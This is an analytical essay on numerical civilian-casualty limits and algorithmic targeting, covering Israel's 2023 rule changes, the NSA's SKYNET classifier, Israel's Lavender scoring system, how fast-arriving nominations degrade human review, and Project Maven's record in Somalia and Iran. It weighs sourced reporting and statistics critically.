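Israel raised its limit on civilian deaths after Hamas attacked it on 7 October 2023. Two sources told the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine that, in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative the Lavender program had marked. The army had previously allowed none for low-ranking targets, according to the article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The magazine's sources said the army allowed more than 100 for some senior commanders.

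*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reconstructs the orders from military records and a New York Times team's interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Many strikes only if officers expected no civilian harm; sometimes up to 5 deaths; rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilian deaths per strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
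| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | Strikes across Gaza may together endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October | No daily limit |
| 5 November | Special permission to endanger more than 10 civilians when the target is low-ranking and poses no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission for nearly all strikes endangering more than 10, except those on the most senior commanders |

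The military already had a four-level scale that allowed 0, 5, 10 or 20 civilian deaths, and the order of 7 October made the top level standard. Officers could now bomb a rank-and-file militant at home among his relatives, when previously they might have waited until he was outside alone. By the formula above, a strike at 90% certainty that kills 20 bystanders makes sense only if letting the man go is at least 22 times as bad as killing a civilian. The law doesn't compare lives this way, and 20 was a maximum, but the ratio gives some idea of how much value the order let officers place on killing a junior fighter.

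On a few occasions, senior generals or political leaders approved strikes on Hamas commanders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. Kingsley cites an estimate that one of these strikes, aimed at Ibrahim Biari, killed at least 125 other people.

Accounts of earlier practice differ. The NZ Herald reported that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said the accepted figure in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level target. Kingsley says officers could sometimes risk five. Accepting 20 for a junior fighter is a large increase from either figure.

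The Israeli military acknowledged to the New York Times that it had changed its rules, but said that its methods had remained lawful. A senior officer said the leadership believed Israel's existence was at stake and also feared an invasion from Lebanon. The military also cited the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. In its earlier reply to +972, quoted by Fortune (2024), the military said that it does not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. It also rejected "outright" any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). The statement about excessive harm is compatible with the reported allowances because the legal test sets no number. Officers could sincerely judge 20 deaths to be proportionate even if critics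 thought that judgement indefensible.

The limits applied to estimates, which were often crude. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers typically assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector. If 80% of a sector's residents had left, a house with 16 prewar occupants would count as holding about three people, few enough to meet even a limit of five. On 16 November 2023, the military hit a house of that size in a largely deserted district while trying to destroy a tunnel. Displaced relatives had moved in, 52 people were inside, and two survivors told the newspaper that at least 42 died.

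### Ceiling or quota?

Supporters of a numerical limit say it makes a moral judgement visible. Sarah Holewinski, then Human Rights Watch's Washington director, told Defense Daily that it forces officials to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before they enter a conflict. The cases partly support this. Reporters could count the high-casualty strikes approved in Iraq because commanders had to ask permission for them. In Gaza, timed orders let reporters trace the loosening to the military leadership on a particular afternoon. If officers had just become more willing to call 20 deaths proportionate, reporters would have had no order to find. But a limit may be visible only to people inside the institution. The Obama administration kept its answer about Afghanistan secret, and the public learned about the Israeli orders from soldiers and officials who mostly spoke anonymously.

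A limit is also supposed to make clear who is responsible. It does this for strikes above the limit, which a named superior has to approve, but responsibility for strikes below it can be unclear. The Israeli leadership accepted up to 20 deaths per strike in general, while mid-ranking officers chose which houses to hit, and an officer could easily regard the deaths as already approved.

Opponents worry that a ceiling can turn into a quota. Michael Schmitt, the legal scholar who co-wrote the article on doubt in targeting, told the New York Times that officers might read the 500-a-day order that way. Military officials described the order as a precaution to restrain the number of strikes. It lasted only two days, so it provides little evidence for either view. While it was in force, 25 strikes at 20 deaths each would have reached the daily limit. After it was removed, there was no limit on the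 total, and officers could approve as many strikes as they considered legal.

A subtler danger is that officers stop trying to reduce harm once their estimate is under the limit. Some of what happened in Gaza fits this. The order of 7 October made warning shots optional, and officers then rarely used them. According to Kingsley, the air force also sometimes dropped one-ton bombs where smaller ones would have been enough. Haste and anger could also explain both. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, by Airwars, a London group that monitors civilian harm, reports 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. The group had never documented even a quarter as many in a comparable period. But a higher limit would have led to more such strikes even if every officer had tried to minimize deaths, so the count can't show whether anyone treated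 the limit of 20 as a goal.

Chris Woods, who directed Airwars in 2021, told Defense Daily that there was "strong evidence" that lower limits lead to fewer civilian deaths. That is plausible, but armies also tend to set low limits when the fighting is less urgent, which would reduce deaths anyway. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that the zero limit against Islamic State backfired because it prolonged the war and gave the group more time to commit atrocities. Military Times reported that planners did spare seven buildings the group used as headquarters in Raqqa early in the campaign, because civilians were too close. Nobody has shown how many people the delay harmed, so Deptula's argument is hard to weigh against the lives the limit saved.

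Garlasco's objection is harder to answer. He asked what use a limit is if the military never checks its estimates against the actual deaths. In March 2017 a US strike on two snipers in Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were in the building, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. In Gaza, the Israeli military's own reviews rarely tried to count the civilian dead, according to Kingsley, so officers could not tell how a limit of 20 compared with the number of civilians they were killing.

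This is a better reason to check the estimates than to abandon the limit. Since 2018, US commanders have still had to judge whether expected civilian deaths are excessive, but outsiders have had no standard number for judging whether commanders have become more willing to accept such deaths.

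## Where the cut-off was set in SKYNET and Lavender

Neither the United States nor Israel has published a score cut-off that it used to select people, though reporters were able to find out the casualty limits. The best public evidence comes from leaked American slides about SKYNET, which searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers, and from Israeli intelligence officers who told reporters about Lavender, which scored people in Gaza.

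### The SKYNET test

*SKYNET* (2012) is a presentation by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, that Edward Snowden leaked. It describes an experiment in which analysts had the phones of seven couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders and wanted to find other people who used phones in the same way. They searched among about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan.

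SKYNET used only metadata, the record of where a phone had been and when it communicated with others, and reduced it to 80 features. One feature was the number of different cell towers a phone had used, because couriers travelled more than most people. The Intercept (2015) reports that a related presentation also listed overnight trips, phones that only received calls, and "excessive SIM or handset swapping".

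The test ran like this:

1. Analysts set aside one of the seven courier phones.
2. They trained a program to tell the other six from ordinary phones. For the ordinary phones they drew 100,000 at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.
3. They checked how highly the program scored the phone they had set aside, compared with the random ones.
4. They repeated this for each of the seven.

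The first SKYNET program measured how similar each phone was to the average courier's. When the cut-off was set to miss half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged between 20% and 43% of the random phones, depending on the features used, compared with 50% for guessing.

The analysts then tried a random forest, which trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their votes into a score. It wrongly flagged only 0.18% of the random phones while still missing half the couriers. To get more training data, they searched the agency's reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

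The analysts compared every version at the same 50% miss rate, so the second fall in the false-alarm rate came from a better program, at least on this test, rather than from a stricter trade-off. One slide reports very low false-alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them". The slides give no reason for choosing half and don't show that anyone later used this cut-off in an operation.

### From 100,000 phones to 55 million

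A rate of 0.18% across 55 million phones amounts to 99,000 phones, and a rate of 0.008% amounts to 4,400. To work out what share of the flagged phones would belong to couriers, we also need the number of couriers, which nobody has published. For the table, we assume that there are 2,000 couriers and that each phone belongs to a different person.

| | Random forest | Random forest with extra training phones |
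|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| Innocent people flagged | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Couriers flagged (half of an assumed 2,000) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Couriers as a share of everyone flagged | 1% | 19% |

The better version was 6,250 times as likely to flag a given courier as a given innocent person. But if there were 2,000 couriers, only one phone in 27,500 would belong to one, so about four out of five people it flagged would still be innocent. And 2,000 is probably too high for a group that served a few men in hiding. With 200 couriers, only 2% of the people flagged by the better version would be couriers, and 0.1% of those flagged by the other version.

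The assumption that none of the random phones belonged to a courier slightly exaggerates the problem. If there were 2,000 couriers, a random draw of 100,000 phones would include three or four of theirs, and the program would flag about two. The better version flagged only eight random phones, so a quarter of its apparent false alarms might have been couriers' phones. Allowing for that raises the share of flagged phones that belong to couriers from 19% to about 23%.

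Whether a list like this is useful depends on what happens to the people on it. An analyst may think it worthwhile to search five people's records to find one courier, even if the other four would object to the loss of privacy, but no one could defend killing all five.

### Was the test any good?

Patrick Ball, who leads research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, complained to Ars Technica that the NSA had very few known terrorists with which to train and test its program. He added that the results would be worthless if the agency had tested the program on the same records it used for training, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*

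The NSA avoided testing on its training data for the couriers by setting each one aside in turn. It is less clear whether it did so for the random phones. If analysts trained the forest on the same 100,000 phones they used to count false alarms, the forest had already learned that those phones were innocent, and it would do worse on the other 54.9 million. Ball was milder when he wrote to SC Magazine, calling random forests a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

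His complaint about the small number of couriers is hard to answer. With only seven couriers, the "50% miss rate" depends on three or four phones. A program that catches four out of seven could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The 0.008% false alarm rate also rests on only eight phones, so the number of false alarms among 55 million phones could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. These ranges also assume that the seven were typical couriers, but the agency already knew about them, and couriers it hadn't noticed may have been more careful with their phones.

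Another measure on the same slide got worse. The analysts ranked each courier among the random phones and averaged the reciprocals of the ranks, so first place counts as 1 and tenth place as 0.1. The extra training data lowered this average from 1/9.9 to 1/14, although it cut false alarms by more than 95%. With only seven couriers, one phone falling from second place to fourth would be enough to explain the drop.

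The analysts also ran the program on all 55 million phones and looked at the 500 with the highest scores. The agency already had 21 of them under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track", but a person under surveillance isn't necessarily a courier. The Intercept found members of Pakistan's spy agency among the top scorers, along with someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

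That count may also be partly circular. The extra training phones came from the agency's own reports about couriers, so the agency was probably watching some of them already. Unless analysts removed those phones from the ranking, the phones would have scored highly just because the program had trained on them. There is no mention of this removal in the slides. Before the agency added the extra phones, the top 500 contained only five phones under surveillance, which is still about eight times what chance would produce. The program had probably found a real pattern, though it covered a much broader group than couriers.

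### The journalist at the top of the list

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His slide describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes where he works. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" belonged to neither. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to travel where its members are and talk to people who know them.

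Zaidan already had a number on a terrorist watch list, so the suspicion doesn't seem to have originated with SKYNET. That makes the slide weaker evidence for the program. If he was innocent, the watch list and the program were both wrong about him, but analysts who used the watch list to check the program would have recorded a success.

A stricter cut-off would have excluded him only if it also excluded everyone else who had travelled that route, because he had the highest score among them. To flag others on the route but not him, the program would have needed another kind of information, such as his occupation, which the analysts had on the slide.

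### Did anyone die because of SKYNET?

Nothing published shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites the Guardian writer Martin Robbins, who questioned whether anyone had used the program's output to choose targets. The article considers it more likely that such analysis was one of several sources. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), which hosts the related presentation, lists "analytic triage" after the automated steps, so people presumably sorted through the results.

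Zaidan sued the US government, arguing that his appearance in the SKYNET slides meant he was on its list of people to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2018 that he could not bring the case. The judge called the link between the SKYNET list and the kill list "mere speculation" and noted that Zaidan had not alleged that anyone on the SKYNET list had been targeted in a drone strike. She was deciding whether he had alleged enough to sue, and did not rule on whether the link existed.

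The strongest evidence that SKYNET contributed to strikes is a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." This confirms that phone records contributed to strikes, but not that SKYNET did. The NSA refused to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the program. The 99,000 is therefore the number of innocent people one version would have flagged at one cut-off, and it would be wrong to describe them as people the United States had chosen to kill.

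### What Lavender scored

Reports allege that Lavender was much more closely connected to killing than SKYNET was. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

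The program learned from data on known operatives and then looked for similar people. The magazine found examples of incriminating features in a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The book doesn't name Lavender, so the program may not have used these features. If it did, the war would have raised people's scores, since Palestinians "change phones all the time" in wartime, according to one officer. A cut-off that worked in September 2023 could then have flagged many more civilians in November, even if nobody had changed it.

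In February 2023, a Unit 8200 officer gave a talk about a tool that Human Rights Watch (2024) believes was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a program on a list of known members of a class and a large group of people whose status nobody has checked. SKYNET's analysts did something similar when they assumed that the users of their randomly selected phones were innocent.

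With this method, the program can directly learn only how likely someone is to be on the list of known militants. If the list contains a quarter of all militants, and they are typical of the rest, then a man who is 80% likely to be a militant is only 20% likely to be on the list. Designers can convert one probability into the other only if they know what share of militants the list covers and the listed militants are typical. The second condition seems doubtful here. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known militants were probably more senior than the people the army was now looking for.

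A rating of 80 may therefore have meant something quite different from an 80% chance. Human Rights Watch concludes that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and is inadequate for identifying targets. That conclusion is a bit too sweeping, since anyone can measure how often a program is wrong, however it learned, by investigating a random sample of the people it flags.

### The sample behind the 90%

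According to +972 Magazine's sources, Israeli army officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and judged that about 90% were correct. The army then reportedly allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking into why the program had picked each person.

The 10% error rate is the share of flagged cases that were wrong, which is a different measure from SKYNET's. If it still applied when the list reached 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were not militants. To compare the two programs, we need a base rate for Gaza. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that Israeli military intelligence lists 47,653 people as active in the two groups' military wings. If the intelligence list is right, about 2% of the population were militants,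 and 3,700 wrong flags among everyone else give a false-positive rate of 0.16%.

| | SKYNET (first random forest) | Lavender (reported peak) |
|---|---|---|
| Number scored | 55 million | 2.3 million |
| Real targets | 2,000 (assumed) | 47,653 (Israeli list) |
| False-positive rate | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| Share of flagged cases that are wrong | 99% | 10% |

The two false-positive rates are almost the same, but SKYNET's list is nearly all wrong while Lavender's is mostly right, because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. The Lavender column combines figures from different dates and sources, so it is only a rough guide.

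The staff's definition of "correct" matters more than random error in the sample, which is a minor concern. With 300 people, 90% correct would mean a true figure of roughly 86% to 93%. The staff were checking for affiliation with Hamas, and a source who worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a police officer on the list as a success. They also presumably relied on other intelligence records, since they could hardly interview people in Gaza, so they could have missed an error in those records.

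The sample may also have missed mistakes about who had the phone. B. said that most of Lavender's errors occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". Checking that the named person belonged to Hamas would not reveal that his phone changed hands the following week. If 90% of the names were right and 95% of the phones were still with their owners, about 86% of strikes would be aimed at the right man.

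### "Bring us more targets"

The 90% figure also applied only to the cut-off in force when staff took the sample. B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He blamed constant pressure from above to produce more targets, and said people shouted at his team because it finished its targets so quickly.

Lowering the cut-off made the list longer. Four sources gave the figure of 37,000, which B. described as a peak, since the number rose and fell with the cut-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the army's sample came from a list of 20,000 people, 10% of them wrongly flagged. If a lower cut-off added 17,000 more, 30% of them wrongly flagged, the error rate for the whole list would rise to 19%. An officer who still quoted 10% would understate the number of wrongly flagged people by 3,400. None of the sources mentioned a second sample. RUSI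 notes another reported claim, that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, which would have removed the other obvious way to notice a rise in errors.

As well as the score, officers could adjust who was entered into "Where's Daddy?", a separate program that alerted them when a marked man entered his home. One source said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this had been a serious decision, and said that "such decisions were not made at high levels". By his account, the number of strikes the army could carry out determined how far down the list it went.

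Some officers defended the program. One said that verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war you accept the machine's margin of error. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That comparison is reasonable, but it needs an error rate for officers working without Lavender in the same weeks, and nobody has published one. It also leaves out that in earlier wars the army had bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after investigating each of them at length. The army could not have drawn up a list of 37,000 people without some kind of automation.

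### The twenty-second check

Before a strike on a junior target, an officer had to confirm that the person was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, often only listening for a male voice. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers still had to estimate the harm to bystanders, within limits the army had already raised.

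This check could remove women the program had flagged by mistake, but not wrongly flagged men. According to B., officers made fuller checks early on but dropped them once the program seemed to be right most of the time.

In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, doctoral researcher Emelie Andersin argues that if these accounts are correct, it was unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths were foreseeable. Foreseeable error can't be enough on its own to make using a system unlawful, because every way of identifying people in war produces some errors. Her point about safeguards is stronger, because an army with a list on which one name in ten is wrong, and with access to the raw intelligence, can usually do more to check each target than listen for a male voice.

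### What the Israeli military says

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), calls the claim that Lavender selects targets by itself "completely false". In a statement last updated in October 2026, it describes Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says an analyst must examine each person independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. It adds that being listed in the database cannot be the only basis for an attack. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan also describe such tools as only "a very preliminary" part of the process, according to Opinio Juris.

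Much of the military's statement could be true even if the officers' accounts are too, since the military is describing its procedures and the officers are describing what they did. A twenty-second check of a recording might even have been recorded as an examination. But in its response to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, whom +972 Magazine identifies as "Col. Yoav". He described a tool that found dangerous people by their resemblance to known militants, and said it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. The army may have stopped using that tool before the war, or the denial may depend on a narrow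 meaning of "predict".

RUSI points out that nobody can settle the facts unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. In the meantime, the main claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Who says so |
|---|---|
| The army had a tool that ranked people, and its staff set the cut-off | A colonel, in a recorded lecture |
| Lavender exists | The IDF, which calls it a database |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers; the IDF denies that it had such a kill list |
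| A sample showed 90% accuracy | Anonymous officers |
| Officers lowered the cut-off when they ran short of targets | One anonymous officer, B. |
| The check took about 20 seconds | B. |

The officers also disagree about how long the mass bombing of junior militants went on. One of them, E., said it lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. The army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, so if E. is right, the approval came just as the bombing was ending. Another source said the army began tracking everyone on the list only when ground troops entered Gaza, a few weeks into the war. The officers may have served in different units and seen different parts of the campaign. Multiplying 37,000 by 10% therefore doesn't give a reliable count of people killed by mistake.

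### The two cut-offs compared

NSA analysts fixed the share of couriers they would miss and reported the resulting false-positive rate. This is a sensible way to compare two versions of a program, but it makes a search for very rare people look far more accurate than it is. The Israeli officers reported the share of selections that were correct, which is closer to what a commander needs to know before a strike. But their figure leaves out the militants the program missed, so it can't show how many more the army would have missed by requiring a higher rating.

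Technical and intelligence staff seem to have set both cut-offs. The 50% in the NSA test came from the analysts who built the program. In Israel, the colonel's "we" refers to a data science unit, and B. describes day-to-day changes to the cut-off within targeting teams. No public document shows a minister or senior general in either country approving a particular score, whereas the order that raised Israel's casualty limit had a time and date.

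There is no public evidence that the SKYNET cut-off moved, or that the agency ever settled on one for operations. For Lavender, B.'s testimony describes two changes. On some days officers accepted a lower rating, and at other times they defined a "Hamas operative" more broadly, after which the program began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Checking a second sample would have distinguished these changes. Accepting lower ratings should have pushed the accuracy below 90%, but under the broader definition the police officers would have counted as correct, so the figure could have stayed the same.

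## Human review when targets arrive faster

The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each Lavender target was applying his own threshold. A reviewer approves a nomination unless they find enough evidence against it, and how much they find depends partly on how long they look. An army can therefore let more mistakes through by sending its reviewers more names, without changing the program's cut-off or the written rule.

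### A tenth of the time

Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work ten hours a day, or 6,000 minutes in all. They can spend an hour on each nomination if a program sends them 100 a day, but only six minutes if a faster program sends 1,000.

The effect of losing those minutes depends on how quickly reviewers find mistakes. Suppose, for simplicity, that one nomination in ten is wrong, that reviewers never reject a correct one, and that a reviewer who looks at a wrong one for *t* minutes has a 1 − e^(−*t*/20) chance of noticing the mistake. That chance is 95% after an hour and 26% after six minutes.

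| | 100 nominations a day | 1,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes for each | 60 | 6 |
| Wrong nominations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong nominations that reviewers catch | 9.5 | 26 |
| Wrong nominations that they approve | 0.5 | 74 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 0.6% | 7.6% |

Ten times as many nominations lead to about 150 times as many wrong approvals, even though a human approves every target in both columns, as the rule requires.

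The hour-long review lets through one mistake in 20, so passing it multiplies the odds that a target is real by 20, from 9 to 1 to 180 to 1. Passing the six-minute review raises the odds only to about 12 to 1. If near certainty means 95%, or 19 to 1, only the hour-long review of the two meets the standard.

Under these assumptions, reviewers need about 15 minutes per nomination to keep the approved list 95% correct, so the headquarters can handle about 400 nominations a day. A commander who wants to process 1,000 a day has to find 15 more reviewers, get better nominations or accept more mistakes.

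Staffs don't spend equal time on every target. A radar station in open desert may need little checking, and analysts may have examined many targets long before a war begins. Checking in advance leaves less to review on the first day, but a building's use can change between the check and the strike.

### Trusting the program

Reviewers may also give a program's answer more weight than its record justifies. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it can lead people to follow a recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Some deference is sensible, since a reviewer with only six minutes to decide should not ignore a program that is right nine times in ten.

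In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared volunteers who performed a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Volunteers without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it missed events that it failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when fully reliable instruments showed it was wrong.

In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national-security setting. Participants received advice from a human or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make reviewers worse. But the participants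 were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so we can't infer from the results how often a trained analyst would defer to a targeting program.

Even a reviewer with no such bias catches few additional mistakes if they look at the same information as the program. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of mistakes together miss 1%, but if both rely on the same outdated database, they may miss the same 10%.

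### What Maven detects

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up targeting with AI, is the American system that raises these problems most directly. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation published jointly by Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) describes its two main parts. Computer-vision algorithms trained on huge amounts of drone footage and other imagery pick out objects such as vehicles and people. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and written reports on one screen, where staff can track targets and study their movements. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement.

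Early versions of Maven were often worse than people at identifying objects. In one early test, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In her book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%. We can infer little from these old figures about the software in use in 2026. They also leave out how often the program mistook lorries for tanks, the error that would put lorry drivers at risk.

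Better detection would not have prevented the most troubling early case. In October 2019, US special forces raided the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the Islamic State leader. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the Intercept version of the investigation. A man named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

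If Barakat's account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and people wrongly decided that it was a threat. Nobody would have had to judge the vehicle if Maven had missed it too. A program that finds more vehicles gives a commander more of these decisions to make, and in a raid the commander may have only seconds for each.

### The first day of the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. According to Just Security, the first day's total was ten times the number of targets that staff could process before Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

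In a sworn statement, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows. The military used those workflows to direct over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer the review time per target from that rate, because many people can check files at once and they may have checked some before the war. To know how much review the targets got, we would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each file and how many nominations they rejected. The tenfold increase matches the worked example only if the number of reviewers stayed the same and Maven did none of their checking.

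The totals show how accurate the review had to be. If 99% of the first day's targets were correct, about ten were wrong.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. A headquarters that measures success by the number of targets will tend to see a slow reviewer as an obstacle. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

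### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's investigation is the main attempt to measure whether Maven changed the number of civilians killed. Manson reported that the system arrived at a US special forces base in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which we can calculate the deaths per strike:

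| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The added strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the other 19 came from a rise in deaths per strike.

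The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The later share was somewhat more than one in five, so the evidence of a rise is a little stronger than that, but still weak.

A bigger problem is that Trump had already lifted the near-certainty requirements for parts of Somalia in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Shabibi himself mentions this change, the delegation of strike approval to lower ranks, and greater use of contractors. The Intercept (2019) had already reported that experts considered the looser rules a possible cause of civilian deaths.

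In a separate count, Amnesty International recorded 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. Of the 2017 strikes, 34 came after the March rule change, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. That is about 3.8 a month for the rest of 2017, compared with 3.9 a month in 2018, so the pace hardly changed when Maven arrived. An older Airwars analysis dates the increase to July 2017 rather than the spring, but that is still five months too early for Maven to have started it.

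The two-year comparison obscures the effect of the change in rules because its "before" period covers about 15 months under the strict rules and nearly nine months under the loose ones, while its "after" period falls entirely under the loose ones. The figures would probably have looked worse in the second period even without Maven.

Maven may still have contributed. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and the yearly counts above run only to the end of 2018, halfway through the later period. Shabibi concedes that establishing AI's role from the available cases is "nigh impossible", since the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. His claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is better supported, but the same data can't show that it failed to do so. The table would show the same figures if, for example, the looser rules alone would have raised deaths to 0.7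 per strike and Maven brought them down to 0.52.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Counts of the dead vary. Iran said more than 150 people died, a figure AFP could not verify when it published *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). UN and Iranian officials put the toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Bloomberg's later investigation counted at least 123 children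 among the dead.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, shows that the building was inside the base until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. A US database still listed the site as a military facility in 2026.

In June, Bloomberg reported that an American intelligence analyst had worked out in 2019 that the site was a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, and the correction never reached commanders. At least two databases for analysts' remarks lacked this connection. All these details come from the Russian state outlet RT's summary of Bloomberg's report, a summary that E. Pluribus Unum (2026) reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason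 for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*.

An internet search might also have exposed the error. Reuters found that the school had a website and years of online activity (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation published in The Business Standard).

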